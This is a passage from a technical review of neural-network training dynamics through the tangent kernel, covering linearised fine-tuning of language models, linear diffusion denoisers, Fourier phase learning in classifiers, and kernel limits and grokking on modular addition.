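With small steps, the networks did no better than regression with the starting kernel. With large steps, the kernel gained a fast mode that lined up with the hidden direction, and the test error was a quarter lower than with that regression. Networks trained with Adam did better still. Wang and colleagues warn against treating a heavy tail as the cause of good performance, because the two did not occur together in other experiments.

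### Networks compared with their linearisations

The wide networks of Lee and colleagues matched their linearisations because small steps and great width kept the kernel nearly constant. Fort and colleagues studied more ordinary training, using ResNet20, a small image network, on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs for up to 200 epochs (passes through the training set). At various points they copied the network, linearised the copy around its current parameters and trained only the linearised version from then on. Its performance shows how good a kernel the network had learned by that point.

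The kernel improved quickly. After three or four epochs of ordinary training, the linearised network's error was at most a third of the error with the starting kernel. After 30 to 90 epochs, the linearised network essentially matched the fully trained one. The kernel changed rapidly at first, then kept changing throughout training at a slow, roughly constant speed. The same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, so the scheduled drops in learning rate during standard training didn't cause it.

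Fort and colleagues also continued ordinary training from each point with a very low learning rate. From points in the first few epochs, this still beat the linearised network, so step size alone could not explain the gap, and a changing kernel helped even when steps were small. From later points, the two did equally well. A kernel frozen partway through training can therefore describe slow training from then on, even when the kernel at initialisation can't.

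*Mode Dynamics* offers a more recent comparison on a much simpler task. Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, fitted sin x on an interval with one hidden layer of 32, 64 or 128 units, using five random starts for each width. Honarvar tested the linear approximation in two ways:

- train the linearised network on the task and compare its final function with the real network's
- record how the real network's parameters moved, then use the starting derivatives to predict how its output changed

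The linearised network still predicted the learned function well, but the prediction from the recorded parameter movements grew steadily worse during training. Both can happen because the linearised network is trained on the target, so training can correct its errors and bring it to nearly the same function along a different path. Agreement between the final functions therefore doesn't show that the real kernel stayed constant. When Honarvar recalculated the derivatives along the real network's path, the ten most important directions of parameter movement were enough to reconstruct the output with an R² of 0.998 after 20,000 epochs.

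*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked a vision transformer's kernel on ten training examples over 800 epochs. Its distance from a reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 epochs and then stayed near zero. By about epoch 200, the pattern of kernel values had stopped changing visibly. Ten examples are a small sample, and a kernel may stop moving because training has slowed. Still, the result agrees with that of Fort and colleagues in that most of the change comes early.

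### How early is early?

Defenders of the frozen-kernel model reply that it was meant to describe only part of training. Any smooth network is close to its linearisation near its initial parameters, so the initial kernel should predict the first steps of training and any training that changes the parameters only slightly.

Theory supports this for a short enough time. Wang and colleagues study a two-layer network whose first layer is trained with a fixed step size, while the number of examples n, the number of input coordinates and the width all grow together. They prove that the kernel changes by order 1/n over any fixed number of steps. But the rates at which the error shrinks are also of order 1/n, so the result covers only a phase in which the network removes a tiny part of the error. Their proof that training eventually fits the data allows step sizes that grow in proportion to n, and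 it doesn't guarantee that the kernel stays the same.

Kalvankar's experiments give more useful support. Even at width 128, where the kernel changed a lot, the waves disappeared from the error in roughly the order that the starting rates predict. The starting kernel predicted this order better than it predicted the final loss.

For image networks, the starting kernel stops describing training accurately within the first few epochs, because these contain thousands of steps and most of the kernel's rapid change. "Early training" therefore has to mean the period in which the kernel has changed little, and the only way to find its length is to measure the kernel or compare the network with its linearisation.

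### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a new task. It looks like a natural case for linearisation because the model's outputs often need only a small correction, and a smaller correction makes κ smaller. Malladi and colleagues (2023) extended kernel theory to language models that start from pretrained weights, and found that some fine-tuning followed the kernel but some did not.

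Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, encouraged linear behaviour by adding a penalty on the distance from the pretrained parameters. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices. They then compared the result with a separately trained linearised model. On SST-2, a task of telling positive from negative sentences, they found:

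| Penalty strength | Distance moved | Difference between outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A strong penalty brought the two models closer together, and strengths up to 10 reduced accuracy only slightly. But how far the parameters moved did not reliably indicate how linear the training was. Raising the penalty from zero to 10 reduced that distance by 87% but the difference between the models' outputs by only 18%. With a weak penalty, the parameters moved less than with none, but the outputs differed more. Similarly, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove that for squared loss the penalty keeps the distance below a fixed limit, but their bound on the difference between outputs still grows with training time.

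The starting kernel was nevertheless useful for comparing tasks. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed it on just 32 examples per task and found its condition number, which measures how unevenly the modes learn. When they trained the same three layers' key matrices (part of the attention mechanism) on four tasks, accuracy rose as the condition number fell:

| Task | Condition number | Accuracy after 10 epochs |
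|---|---|---|
| CoLA, judging grammar | 2,320 | 73.3% |
| SST-2, short film reviews | 451 | 83.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 39 | 88.2% |
| IMDb film reviews | 9.6 | 89.5% |

Within one task, the condition number was much less informative about accuracy. On the Yelp reviews, different choices of layers and matrices gave condition numbers from 39 to 4,167, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. Tasks also differ in many ways besides their kernels, so comparing four of them isn't enough to show that the kernel explains the difference in accuracy.

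Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, used the frozen kernel to design a more efficient fine-tuning method. Their theory predicts that in a model that reads text from left to right, the last positions of a sequence provide the richest training signal because they have access to everything before them. Backpropagating through only the last 100 to 500 positions matched or beat using the whole sequence in nearly all their tests and cut total GPU memory by up to 19%. They treat the kernel as a guide to design rather than an exact account of fine-tuning.

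As evidence that the kernel approximation holds, Kowsher and Chen report that the weights of the eight-billion-parameter model LLaMA 3-8B moved by less than 0.011 on average in every parameter group. This is limited evidence, because many tiny movements can add up to a large change in the output or the kernel. Their measurements of the starting kernel are more informative. At every position they tested in three models, the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues was 1.5 to 5.2 times the largest one. The fastest mode therefore accounts for about a fifth to two thirds of the total learning rate, and if the kernel stays fixed, the model learns most other patterns far more slowly.

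Some researchers linearise models deliberately for task arithmetic, which involves fine-tuning a model separately on several tasks and adding the resulting parameter changes. In a linearised model, the effects of these changes on the output add exactly, because the output is linear in the parameters. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) describes linearisation as central to this method because it makes the combinations more predictable and keeps the tasks more separate.

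Reinforcement learning can also leave a language model close to its linearisation. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied training that rewards a model for answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. They applied the parameter changes from real training runs to the linearised model, as in Honarvar's second test. The linearised model was often a good approximation, and the model's internal features changed little. Even with a frozen kernel, the errors need not decay exponentially in this kind of training, because the loss is not squared error and the model generates its own training examples.

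Nguyen and colleagues argue that this near-linearity explains why such training improves easy problems much more than hard ones. To test the idea under controlled conditions, they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then used reinforcement learning to improve it. They measured how well the kernel suited the labels y with the ratio

yᵀ**K**y / (‖**K**‖ · |y|²)

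where ‖**K**‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared kernel values. Apart from this normalisation, the ratio is the average of the kernel's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the target each mode contains. In the frozen-kernel model with squared loss and zero starting output, it is proportional to the relative speed at which the loss first falls.

The more uneven the original training data, the lower this ratio was for the rare digits and the longer the network took to learn them. Training mostly on rare digits initially increased the share of test images that the network classified correctly at least once in several attempts, but with longer training that share fell again because the network forgot the common digits.

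## Multi-layer linear networks and image denoisers: independent modes without exponential decay

When the kernel changed on the circle, the Fourier waves began to affect each other and their errors stopped decaying exponentially. Either effect can occur without the other. Linear networks, which have layers but no activation functions, are simple enough to show this exactly.

Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, studied such networks as denoisers in diffusion models. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step a denoiser, normally a large neural network, estimates the clean image from a noisy one. Wang and Pehlevan replaced the large network with a linear map, trained separately for each noise level.

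### A filter as wide as the signal

Take signals of N values arranged in a ring, with mean zero, and add independent noise of variance σ² to every value. The denoiser slides a single filter of N weights round the ring. This multiplies frequency k of its input by a number g_k, the gain, which is the kth Fourier coefficient of the filter. If the clean training signals have variance V_k at frequency k, the expected squared error there is

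(1 − g_k)² V_k + g_k² σ²

The first term is signal that the denoiser removes, and the second is noise that it lets through. The best gain is V_k/(σ² + V_k), which is near 1 where the signal is much stronger than the noise and near 0 where it is much weaker.

Each output is linear in the filter weights, so the kernel is exactly constant. Wang and Pehlevan include the learning rate η in the gradient flow, which gives

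dg_k/dt = −2Nη [ (σ² + V_k) g_k − V_k ]

The gain at frequency k approaches its best value exponentially at the rate 2Nη(σ² + V_k), and no other frequency affects it. The factor N appears because each filter weight acts at all N positions.

The training signals don't need any symmetry. Only V_k enters the equation, and shifting a signal doesn't change the strength of its frequencies, so the filter learns what it would have learned from every shifted copy. The architecture determines the modes, whose rates depend on the data. Natural images vary most at low frequencies, so the denoiser learns those first. The ratio between the rates of two frequencies shrinks as the noise increases. For variances of 1 and 0.01, it is 50 at σ = 0.1 and 2 at σ = 1.

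Exponential learning of the gains doesn't make the generated images improve exponentially. As the noise level σ falls during generation, each wave x in the image follows

dx/dσ = (1 − g) x/σ

With an untrained denoiser, g = 0 and the wave shrinks in proportion to σ, almost to nothing. With the best gains, it ends with nearly the right variance V. The final amplitude depends exponentially on the combined gains at all noise levels, and Wang and Pehlevan found that the generated variance follows an S-shaped curve over training. It rises at a time roughly proportional to 1/V, as expected, because the gain matters mostly at noise levels where σ² is below V, and there the learning rate is between 2NηV and 4NηV.

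### A second layer

Now put a second full-width filter after the first. Dropping the index k, the total gain at one frequency is a product g = ab of the two filters' gains. For symmetric filters, whose gains are real numbers, gradient flow gives

da/dt = 2Nη [V − (σ² + V)g] · b

db/dt = 2Nη [V − (σ² + V)g] · a

These are the equations of the two-parameter network uv with a different target, so D = a² − b² again stays constant, and

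dg/dt = 2Nη √(D² + 4g²) · [V − (σ² + V)g]

If the two filters start equal, D is zero. For a positive starting gain the square root is then 2g, which leaves the logistic equation

dg/dt = 4Nη g [V − (σ² + V)g]

Its solution, with g\* = V/(σ² + V) for the best gain, is

g(t) = g\* / [1 + (g\*/g(0) − 1) e^(−4NηVt)]

The table compares one layer with two, for σ = 1, a starting gain of 0.001 and time units in which 2Nη = 1. The entries are percentages of the best gain.

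| Time | One layer, V = 1 | One layer, V = 0.25 | Two layers, V = 1 | Two layers, V = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 71% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 98% | 45% | 2% |
| 5 | 100% | 99.8% | 98% | 6% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

With one layer, both frequencies improve from the start and finish at similar times. With two layers, each frequency barely changes at first, then rises quickly and levels off, and the stronger one has almost finished before the weaker one visibly begins. The separation is greater because the exponent contains V instead of σ² + V, so it lacks the noise term that raises every rate in the one-layer network by the same amount and proportionally speeds up the weak frequencies most.

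The kernel changes throughout training, but the frequencies remain independent because the rate at each frequency depends only on the two gains at that frequency. Shift symmetry alone would not guarantee this independence.

Each frequency has its own D. Where D is much larger than the values g takes during training, the square root hardly changes and the decay is exponential again. A single network can therefore train in the lazy regime at one frequency and follow an S-shaped curve at another.

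### Deep linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found these S-shaped curves in 2013 for fully connected linear networks, where the output is a product of weight matrices applied to the input. The singular values of the training data, which measure the strength of each input-output pattern, take the place of the variances V. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys later work. From small starting weights, a network typically learns the singular values one at a time, largest first. The loss stays almost flat for long stretches and drops sharply each time the network learns another pattern. From large starting weights, the network learns all the singular values together, and faster.

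The flat stretches occur near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases or stays level in some directions. With squared loss, these networks have infinitely many saddle points but no local minima that could trap training permanently. The logistic equation has such a saddle point at g = 0. A frequency that starts exactly there never learns, and one that starts with a negative gain and D = 0 moves towards zero and stays there. In a one-layer network, a frequency can learn from either starting point.

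Wang and Pehlevan extended the equation to L layers with equal gains. The speed of g is then proportional to

L · g^(2 − 2/L) · [V − (σ² + V)g]

With one layer, the error in each mode decays exponentially, and with two, the mode's gain follows the logistic curve. Adding more layers makes the wait before the gain rises more sensitive to its starting value. Making the starting gain a hundred times smaller adds a fixed delay in a two-layer network, but makes the wait about ten times as long in a four-layer network. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, leave the equation for the gain unchanged but move its starting value close to 1, which removes the long initial wait.

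Multiplying layers can also affect which solution training finds. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, considered full-width convolutions followed by one fully connected layer, trained to separate two classes with an exponential loss. Many linear classifiers separate the training data perfectly. Assuming that the loss goes to zero and the weights settle into a fixed direction, they proved that an L-layer network approaches a stationary point of the problem of minimising

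Σ_k |β_k|^(2/L)

among classifiers that separate the data by a fixed margin. The β_k are the Fourier coefficients of the classifier's weights.

A classifier that uses one frequency with amplitude 1 has the same sum of squared amplitudes as one that uses four frequencies with amplitude ½ each. With two layers, the penalty is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, and with four layers it is 1 and 2.8. Deeper networks are therefore more strongly biased towards classifiers with fewer frequencies. In fully connected linear networks with one output, by contrast, Gunasekar and colleagues found that depth does not change the final direction.

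*Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues, 2022) extended the convolutional result from shifts to every finite group of symmetries. For groups whose members don't commute, the Fourier coefficients are matrices, and training favours low-rank ones.

### Why alignment matters

Two full-width convolutions always have the same modes, since both are diagonal in the Fourier basis. Two fully connected layers generally don't, so the logistic equation holds for them only from a special initialization.

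Wang and Pehlevan studied the map W = PPᵀ, in which both layers use the same matrix P. Let u_1 and u_2 be two principal components of the training data (uncorrelated patterns of variation), with variances V_1 > V_2. The overlap u_1ᵀWu_2 measures how much of pattern 2 in the input leaks into pattern 1 in the output. If the overlap is zero for every pair of patterns at the start, which is called aligned initialisation, it stays zero and each pattern follows its own logistic curve.

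With any other start, the overlap rises and then falls. While both gains are small, they grow exponentially at the rates 8ηV_1 and 8ηV_2, and the overlap grows at the average of the two. Once the network has learned pattern 1, the overlap decays at the rate

4η (V_1 − V_2)(1 − g_1/2)

and after it has learned pattern 2 as well, the decay is faster still. If the variances are nearly equal, the first of these decay rates is close to zero. But from similar starting gains the network then learns both patterns at about the same time, so the faster decay soon takes over.

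In the one-layer network, the weights converge exponentially from any initial values, but the formula for the variance of the generated images still requires alignment. Generating an image applies the denoisers for many noise levels in turn. If their weight matrices have different modes, the effect of these steps on one pattern depends on the other patterns, and the final variance has no simple formula.

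A nonzero mean can couple patterns even in one layer. If the denoiser has a trainable bias, the bias interacts with the weights for every pattern that overlaps the mean, and some of those weights can overshoot before settling. The equations are still linear with constant coefficients, so the solution is a sum of exponentials, but not one exponential for each principal component.

### Shortening the filter

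Practical convolutional networks use filters only a few pixels wide. Suppose the filter on the ring has three weights, w_−1, w_0 and w_1. Shifting the input still shifts the output, and the denoiser still multiplies each frequency by a gain. But three weights can't set N gains separately, so the gains must lie on a smooth curve made of a constant and one cycle of a sine wave.

In the one-layer network, the equation for the gains becomes

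dg_j/dt = −2η Σ_k B(j − k) [ (σ² + V_k) g_k − V_k ]

where B(m) is the sum of e^(−2πiml/N) over the filter's positions l. For a full-width filter, B(0) = N and all the other values are zero. For three weights,

B(m) = 1 + 2 cos(2πm/N)

On a ring of 32 values, an error in the gain at one frequency affects the correction at that frequency with coefficient 3 and the correction at the next frequency with coefficient 2.96. Eight frequencies away, the coefficient is still 1. As with uneven training data, the coefficient depends only on the difference between the frequencies, but here the coupling comes from the small number of trainable weights.

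It is easier to solve the equation for the weights themselves. Write χ_d for the average covariance between signal values that are d places apart. The matrix that governs the three weights is

| | w_−1 | w_0 | w_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_−1 | σ² + χ_0 | χ_1 | χ_2 |
| w_0 | χ_1 | σ² + χ_0 | χ_1 |
| w_1 | χ_2 | χ_1 | σ² + χ_0 |

If this matrix were circulant, the outer weights would be neighbours and the two corners would contain χ_1. It has the same form as the kernel matrix of the four-point example with one point missing. Its eigenvectors are the principal components of short patches of signal and, as in that example, generally aren't sampled waves. Training corrects each of these patch patterns exponentially, at a rate of 2Nη times its eigenvalue. This network's kernel is exactly constant and its modes decay exponentially, but its Fourier gains do not learn independently.

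The learned map is still diagonal in the Fourier basis, so during generation the variance of each Fourier wave depends only on the gains at its own frequency. But training has adjusted those gains together with all the others, and Wang and Pehlevan found no closed formula for the result. According to Lawrence and colleagues, earlier work suggests that the classification problem with short filters probably has no closed-form solution either.

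Wang and Pehlevan therefore simulated linear denoisers with square filters on face photographs 32 pixels wide. They expressed the time at which each principal component emerges as a power of its variance, so an exponent of −1 means that a component with a tenth of the variance takes ten times as long. In the generated images, the variance of some components starts too low and rises during training, while that of others starts too high and falls.

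| Filter width in pixels | Exponent, rising components | Exponent, falling components |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.48 | −0.21 |
| 5 | +0.24 | −0.36 |
| 7 | +0.01 | −0.37 |
| 15 | −0.28 | −0.40 |
| 25 | −0.30 | −0.40 |

With 3 × 3 filters, the usual order reverses for the rising components, so a component with a tenth of the variance emerges in about a third of the time. But even the widest filter gives exponents far from −1, so filter width can't be the only reason for the weaker ordering. The starting filter probably contributes, because changing it also changed the exponents.

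### Emergence times in nonlinear denoisers

To test the theory on ordinary networks, Wang and Pehlevan trained nonlinear denoisers and generated images at many points during training. They measured the variance of these images along each principal component of the training data, and said a component had emerged when its variance reached the geometric mean of its initial and final values. They left out components whose variance started within a factor of two of its target, because their emergence times were unreliable.

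| Denoiser | Training data | Rising components | Falling components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Gaussian, 512 dimensions | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| Fully connected | Faces | −0.48 | −0.35 |
| Convolutional U-Net | Faces | about 0 | about 0 |

The Gaussian result is close to the prediction of −1, although the network was deep and nonlinear, had residual connections and ordinary random starting weights, and used the same parameters for all noise levels. On faces the ordering was weaker but still clear. A component with a tenth of the variance took about three times as long if it was rising and 2.2 times as long if it was falling. The power laws fitted well (R² = 0.97 for 57 rising components and 0.92 for 2,914 falling ones). The generated images showed the broad outline of a face early and fine detail later.

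The U-Net is a convolutional network that processes an image at several resolutions and is a standard choice for diffusion models. Its early images showed small coherent patches instead of a blurred face. The rising components then rose at about the same time, and the falling ones fell together somewhat later. The U-Net learned much faster than the fully connected network, which agrees with the N-fold gain from using the same filter everywhere.

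Wang and Pehlevan suggest that short filters couple many frequencies, so a broad band emerges at once. Early in training, a short linear filter approximated their U-Net well. They also varied the depth and the number of channels (filters working in parallel in each layer). At every depth, networks with few channels learned components more slowly and in a more pronounced order, while networks with 128 channels learned nearly all components at once.

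Short filters are therefore an incomplete explanation. The narrow networks were also convolutional, yet they still learned the high-variance components first, whereas the simulated 3 × 3 filter reversed that order for rising components. The linear theory in effect assumes that the network has as many channels as the image, which is three for a colour photograph. Wang and Pehlevan suspect that the ratio of network channels to image channels controls how far a network departs from the theory. If so, the ordering could return in newer diffusion models that work on compressed images with 64 to 768 channels, but they did not test this.

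They also suggest that the ordering could explain why diffusion models get details such as finger joints wrong, since training may stop before the low-variance components have converged. Their results make this more plausible for fully connected denoisers than for convolutional U-Nets, which showed almost no ordering.

### Fourier amplitudes and phases in image classification

However long it trains, a linear convolutional denoiser can reproduce only the variance of each frequency. The images it generates have random phases. A wave's phase determines where its crests lie, and an edge appears where the crests of many waves line up, so images with random phases look like textures with the same statistics everywhere.

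In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) asked how classifiers learn these two kinds of information. If the statistics of a set of images don't change under shifts, the amplitudes of the Fourier coefficients determine all correlations between pairs of pixels, and the phases affect only correlations among larger groups of pixels. Phases matter a great deal to human viewers. For example, combining the amplitudes of a snake photograph with the phases of a bird photograph gives a noisy picture of the bird.

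They trained a two-layer network with 30 hidden units to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases they had swapped between the classes. At first the network did equally well on both sets, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later it did better on the ordinary patches and worse on the swapped ones, because it had begun to use the phases.

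Phase information alone is hard to learn. To measure this difficulty, they constructed two classes of signals with N values that have the same mean and pairwise correlations, and differ only in the distribution of the phase at one frequency. A single artificial neuron learns to tell the two classes apart using a stream of fresh examples. They proved that, when all frequencies have equal variance, the neuron learns nothing useful from far fewer than N³ examples, and that roughly N³ log² N are enough. For a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, N³ is about 17 million.

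The difficulty comes from the start of training. Let *a* be the overlap between the neuron's weights and a wave at the altered frequency. Because the classes have the same pairwise statistics, the loss depends on *a* only through fourth-order terms such as a⁴, whose slope is proportional to a³. Random starting weights have an overlap of about 1/√N, so the slope is tiny and the neuron spends most of its training near the starting point. As in the multi-layer linear networks, the speed of learning depends on how much the network has already learned.

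Real images don't seem to be this hard, and their amplitudes may explain why. In natural images amplitude falls roughly in inverse proportion to frequency, so a few low frequencies have most of the variance. Ricci, Merger and Goldt trained networks on three versions of the texture patches:

- the original patches
- patches with every amplitude set to 1, which leaves only phase information and gives all frequencies equal variance
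- patches in which the lace images had the amplitudes of cotton images, so that only phases distinguished the classes but the amplitudes still fell with frequency

Setting all the amplitudes to 1 delayed learning considerably. With shared natural amplitudes, the network learned much sooner, even though the amplitudes could not help it tell the classes apart. The same happened with ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on a ten-class version of the ImageNet photographs and on CIFAR-100.

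The likely mechanism is that high variance magnifies the phase signal. If the altered frequency has variance V, the fourth-order term in the loss grows by a factor of V². With V near √N, that factor is about N, which makes the term about as large at the start as an ordinary pairwise signal. Ricci, Merger and Goldt conjecture that the neuron then needs only slightly more than N examples to begin learning the phase information. This remains a conjecture because they did not calculate the effect of random noise in the training steps.

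In a simulation with N = 300 and six high-variance frequencies, the neuron first aligned with all six, including the one with the altered phase. It then dropped the other five and settled on that one within N³ steps. The conjecture requires the informative frequency to be among those with high variance, so learning phases at weak, high frequencies would not benefit in the same way.

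## Modular addition: a shift-symmetric task that the frozen kernel generalises poorly on

A frozen kernel can generalise poorly on a task that is simple in terms of Fourier modes. The best-studied example is addition modulo p, which is addition on a clock with p hours. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, each encoded in its own one-hot block, and has one output for every possible answer c. The target for output c is 1 if a + b = c modulo p, and 0 otherwise. The network trains on some of the p² pairs and must predict the answers for the rest.

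### The target and the starting kernel

Write e_k(a) = e^(2πika/p) for a wave with k cycles round the clock. Adding up e_k(a + b − c) over all p frequencies gives p when a + b = c and zero otherwise, so the target for output c is

y_c(a, b) = (1/p) Σ_k e_k(−c) · e_k(a) · e_k(b)

A general function of two numbers contains all p² products e_k(a) e_l(b). This target contains only the p products whose two frequencies match.

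The starting kernel has no preference for matched frequencies. With one-hot inputs, the expected kernel between two pairs depends only on how many of their numbers agree. Call its values K_2, K_1 and K_0 for two, one and no agreements. If the training set contained every pair once, the rates would be

constant: [K_2 + 2(p − 1)K_1 + (p − 1)²K_0]/p²

wave in one number only: [K_2 + (p − 2)K_1 − (p − 1)K_0]/p²

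product of two non-constant waves: (K_2 − 2K_1 + K_0)/p²

For the two-layer ReLU kernel without biases, K_2 = 4, K_1 = 1.88 and K_0 = 0.64. With p = 23 this gives:

| Mode | Number of modes | Rate | In the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Wave in one number only | 44 | 0.056 | No |
| Product, matched frequencies | 22 | 0.0016 | Yes |
| Product, different frequencies | 462 | 0.0016 | No |

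A more direct way to see the problem is to split the kernel into parts. Let δ_a be 1 if the first numbers of two pairs agree and 0 otherwise, and define δ_b in the same way for the second numbers. Then

K = K_0 + (K_1 − K_0)(δ_a + δ_b) + (K_2 − 2K_1 + K_0) δ_a δ_b

The last term is nonzero only between a pair and itself, so it works as a lookup table. It lets the network fit any labels on the training pairs but adds nothing to the outputs on held-out pairs. If the output starts at zero, each output on the held-out pairs is therefore a function of a plus a function of b, and no such sum can represent modular addition.

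The predictions are worse than guesses. Suppose p = 23 and the frozen-kernel model is trained on 528 of the 529 pairs, leaving out (9, 5), whose answer is 14. In the training set, 9 + b takes every value except 14, and so does a + 5. The part of the kernel that depends on one number at a time therefore lowers the score for 14 on the missing pair. After training to convergence, the output for 14 is −0.04 and the output for each of the other 22 answers is 0.05, so the model ranks the right answer last.

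### A lower bound for all kernels with this symmetry

Mohamadi and colleagues proved a general limit on kernel methods that fix their kernel before receiving the training data and are equivariant under permutations. Equivariance here means that renaming the values of a, b and c, each in its own way, changes the predictions only by the same renaming. There is a constant C, independent of p, such that any such method trained on fewer than Cp² random pairs has an expected squared error over all pairs at least half that of a network that always outputs zero.

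The frozen kernel generalises poorly because ordinary addition is exactly as hard for an equivariant method as addition with scrambled names. If we treat the pair and the answer as one input with three parts and subtract the target's average, the target and its scrambled versions are spread evenly over a space of (p − 1)³ dimensions. A kernel method trained on N pairs can only combine Np fixed functions, one for each training pair and possible answer. On average, these functions capture at most a share Np/(p − 1)³ of the target's squared size, or about N/p² for large p. A lookup table that memorises the training pairs and gives the average answer everywhere else captures about the same share, so by this measure a frozen kernel can do little better.

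The bound applies to squared error, and Mohamadi and colleagues left open whether a similar one holds for classification accuracy. The bound also depends on the one-hot encoding, because most renamings of the numbers are not symmetries when the numbers are encoded as points on a circle.

Networks whose kernels can change need fewer examples. Mohamadi and colleagues studied two-layer networks that square the input to each hidden unit. Suppose such a network has width at least 8p but still of order p, it fits the training data, and its correct outputs lead the others by nearly as much as possible relative to its largest weight. Then about p^(5/3) training pairs are enough for a small error rate, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is about 1/p^(1/3) of all pairs. If the network also receives c and predicts whether it is the correct sum, the required share is only about 1/p.

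Mohamadi and colleagues built a network with small weights by hand from matched Fourier waves to show that such networks can solve the task. They measured the size of the weights by the largest one because AdamW, an optimiser often used for this task, implicitly limits it. They did not prove that gradient descent finds such a solution, though it did in their experiments with a tiny penalty on the largest weight.

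In the same experiments, the kernel changed by orders of magnitude more after the network had fitted the training data than before. Reducing the starting weights shrank the gap between training and test accuracy and eventually removed it, although both accuracies then improved more slowly. A network that starts with small enough weights leaves the kernel regime before it can fit its data, as the two-parameter network with small starting weights did.

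### Grokking and the error that weight decay leaves

Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks trained on modular arithmetic could fit their training data perfectly, stay near chance on held-out examples for thousands of steps, and only then generalise. They called this grokking. If the kernel hardly changes until the training data are fitted, a slow change afterwards could explain the delay. But the kernel changes in response to the residual, which is zero at a perfect fit, so something else would have to drive the later change.

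According to Pracher and colleagues, weight decay supplies the missing residual. Let μ be its strength, so that gradient flow becomes dθ/dt = −∇L − μθ. Their theory covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by s multiplies the output by s^D, as in a ReLU network with D layers and no biases. Shrinking all the weights at the relative rate μ then shrinks the output at the relative rate Dμ, and the output is r + y, so

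dr/dt = −T r − Dμ(r + y)

With a frozen kernel, the residual in a mode with rate λ settles at

−Dμ/(λ + Dμ) × (the target's amplitude in that mode)

Slow modes keep the largest share of their error. With the rates in the table above and μ = 0.0001, training would leave 0.03% of the error in the constant mode and 11% of the error in every matched product. Classification accuracy can still be 100%, because a prediction is correct whenever the right answer has the highest output.

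In a real network this leftover residual goes on changing the kernel, through the same third-order tensor that starts the neural tangent hierarchy. Pracher and colleagues simplify the result to a single Fourier direction that the target contains. Let r and y now stand for the residual and target amplitudes in that direction, λ for the kernel's strength along it, and γ for the effect of the residual on that strength. For a network with D = 2,

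dr/dt = −(λ + 2μ) r − 2μy

dλ/dt = −γr − 2μλ

The residual is negative when y is positive, because weight decay makes the output too small. It therefore strengthens the kernel in this direction, while weight decay weakens it. If the residual settles much faster than the kernel moves, we can replace it by its settled value, which leaves

dλ/dt = 2μ [ γy/(λ + 2μ) − λ ]

When μ is small compared with λ, this equation has a simple solution:

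λ(t)² = γy − (γy − λ(0)²) e^(−4μt)

Time enters only through μt. Since t is the step size η times the number of steps, the delay in steps is proportional to 1/(ημ). For example, if λ starts at 10% of its final value and the network generalises once λ reaches 90%, the delay is 0.41/(ημ) steps. With η = 1 and μ = 0.0001, that is about 4,100 steps.

A direction absent from the target has y = 0, and its strength decays at the rate 2μ. When the matched product in this example reaches its threshold, an unmatched product has fallen to 44% of its starting strength. The kernel is therefore stronger at matched frequencies than at unmatched ones, which it was not at the start. Without weight decay the residual would vanish and, in this theory, the kernel would stop changing. Too much weight decay also prevents generalisation, because the final value of λ is then below the threshold.

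Accuracy can jump even though λ grows smoothly. A held-out prediction becomes correct only when the output for the right answer exceeds all the others, and many pairs may reach this point at similar values of λ.

### Two grids of networks

To test the theory, Pracher and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on addition modulo 23, using an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates η and weight decays μ. Each of the 7,560 networks had 256 hidden units and trained on 368 of the 529 pairs for 24,000 steps. Where the product ημ was small, the networks memorised the training pairs but did not generalise before training ended. At larger values, networks grokked in one region of the grid. Stronger weight decay made networks lose their fit to the training pairs, and very large learning rates prevented them from fitting at all. Among the networks that generalised, the step at which held-out accuracy first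 reached 10% followed the predicted 1/(ημ) scaling.

A 42 × 45 grid of one-block Transformers gave a similar map. The derivation doesn't strictly cover Transformers, because their biases, normalisation and attention make them non-homogeneous. They still reached 80% held-out accuracy in a time proportional to 1/(ημ), with a median of 0.92/(ημ) steps.

The grids are stronger evidence for the timing than for the one-mode equations. Pracher and colleagues fitted the kernel strengths to the boundary between memorisation and grokking rather than measuring them. The fitted starting strength is only 0.03% below the threshold, and the fit includes an extra factor that makes the growth 25 times slower than the equations predict. Pracher and colleagues treat these values as effective quantities that don't give the real size of the kernel's growth.

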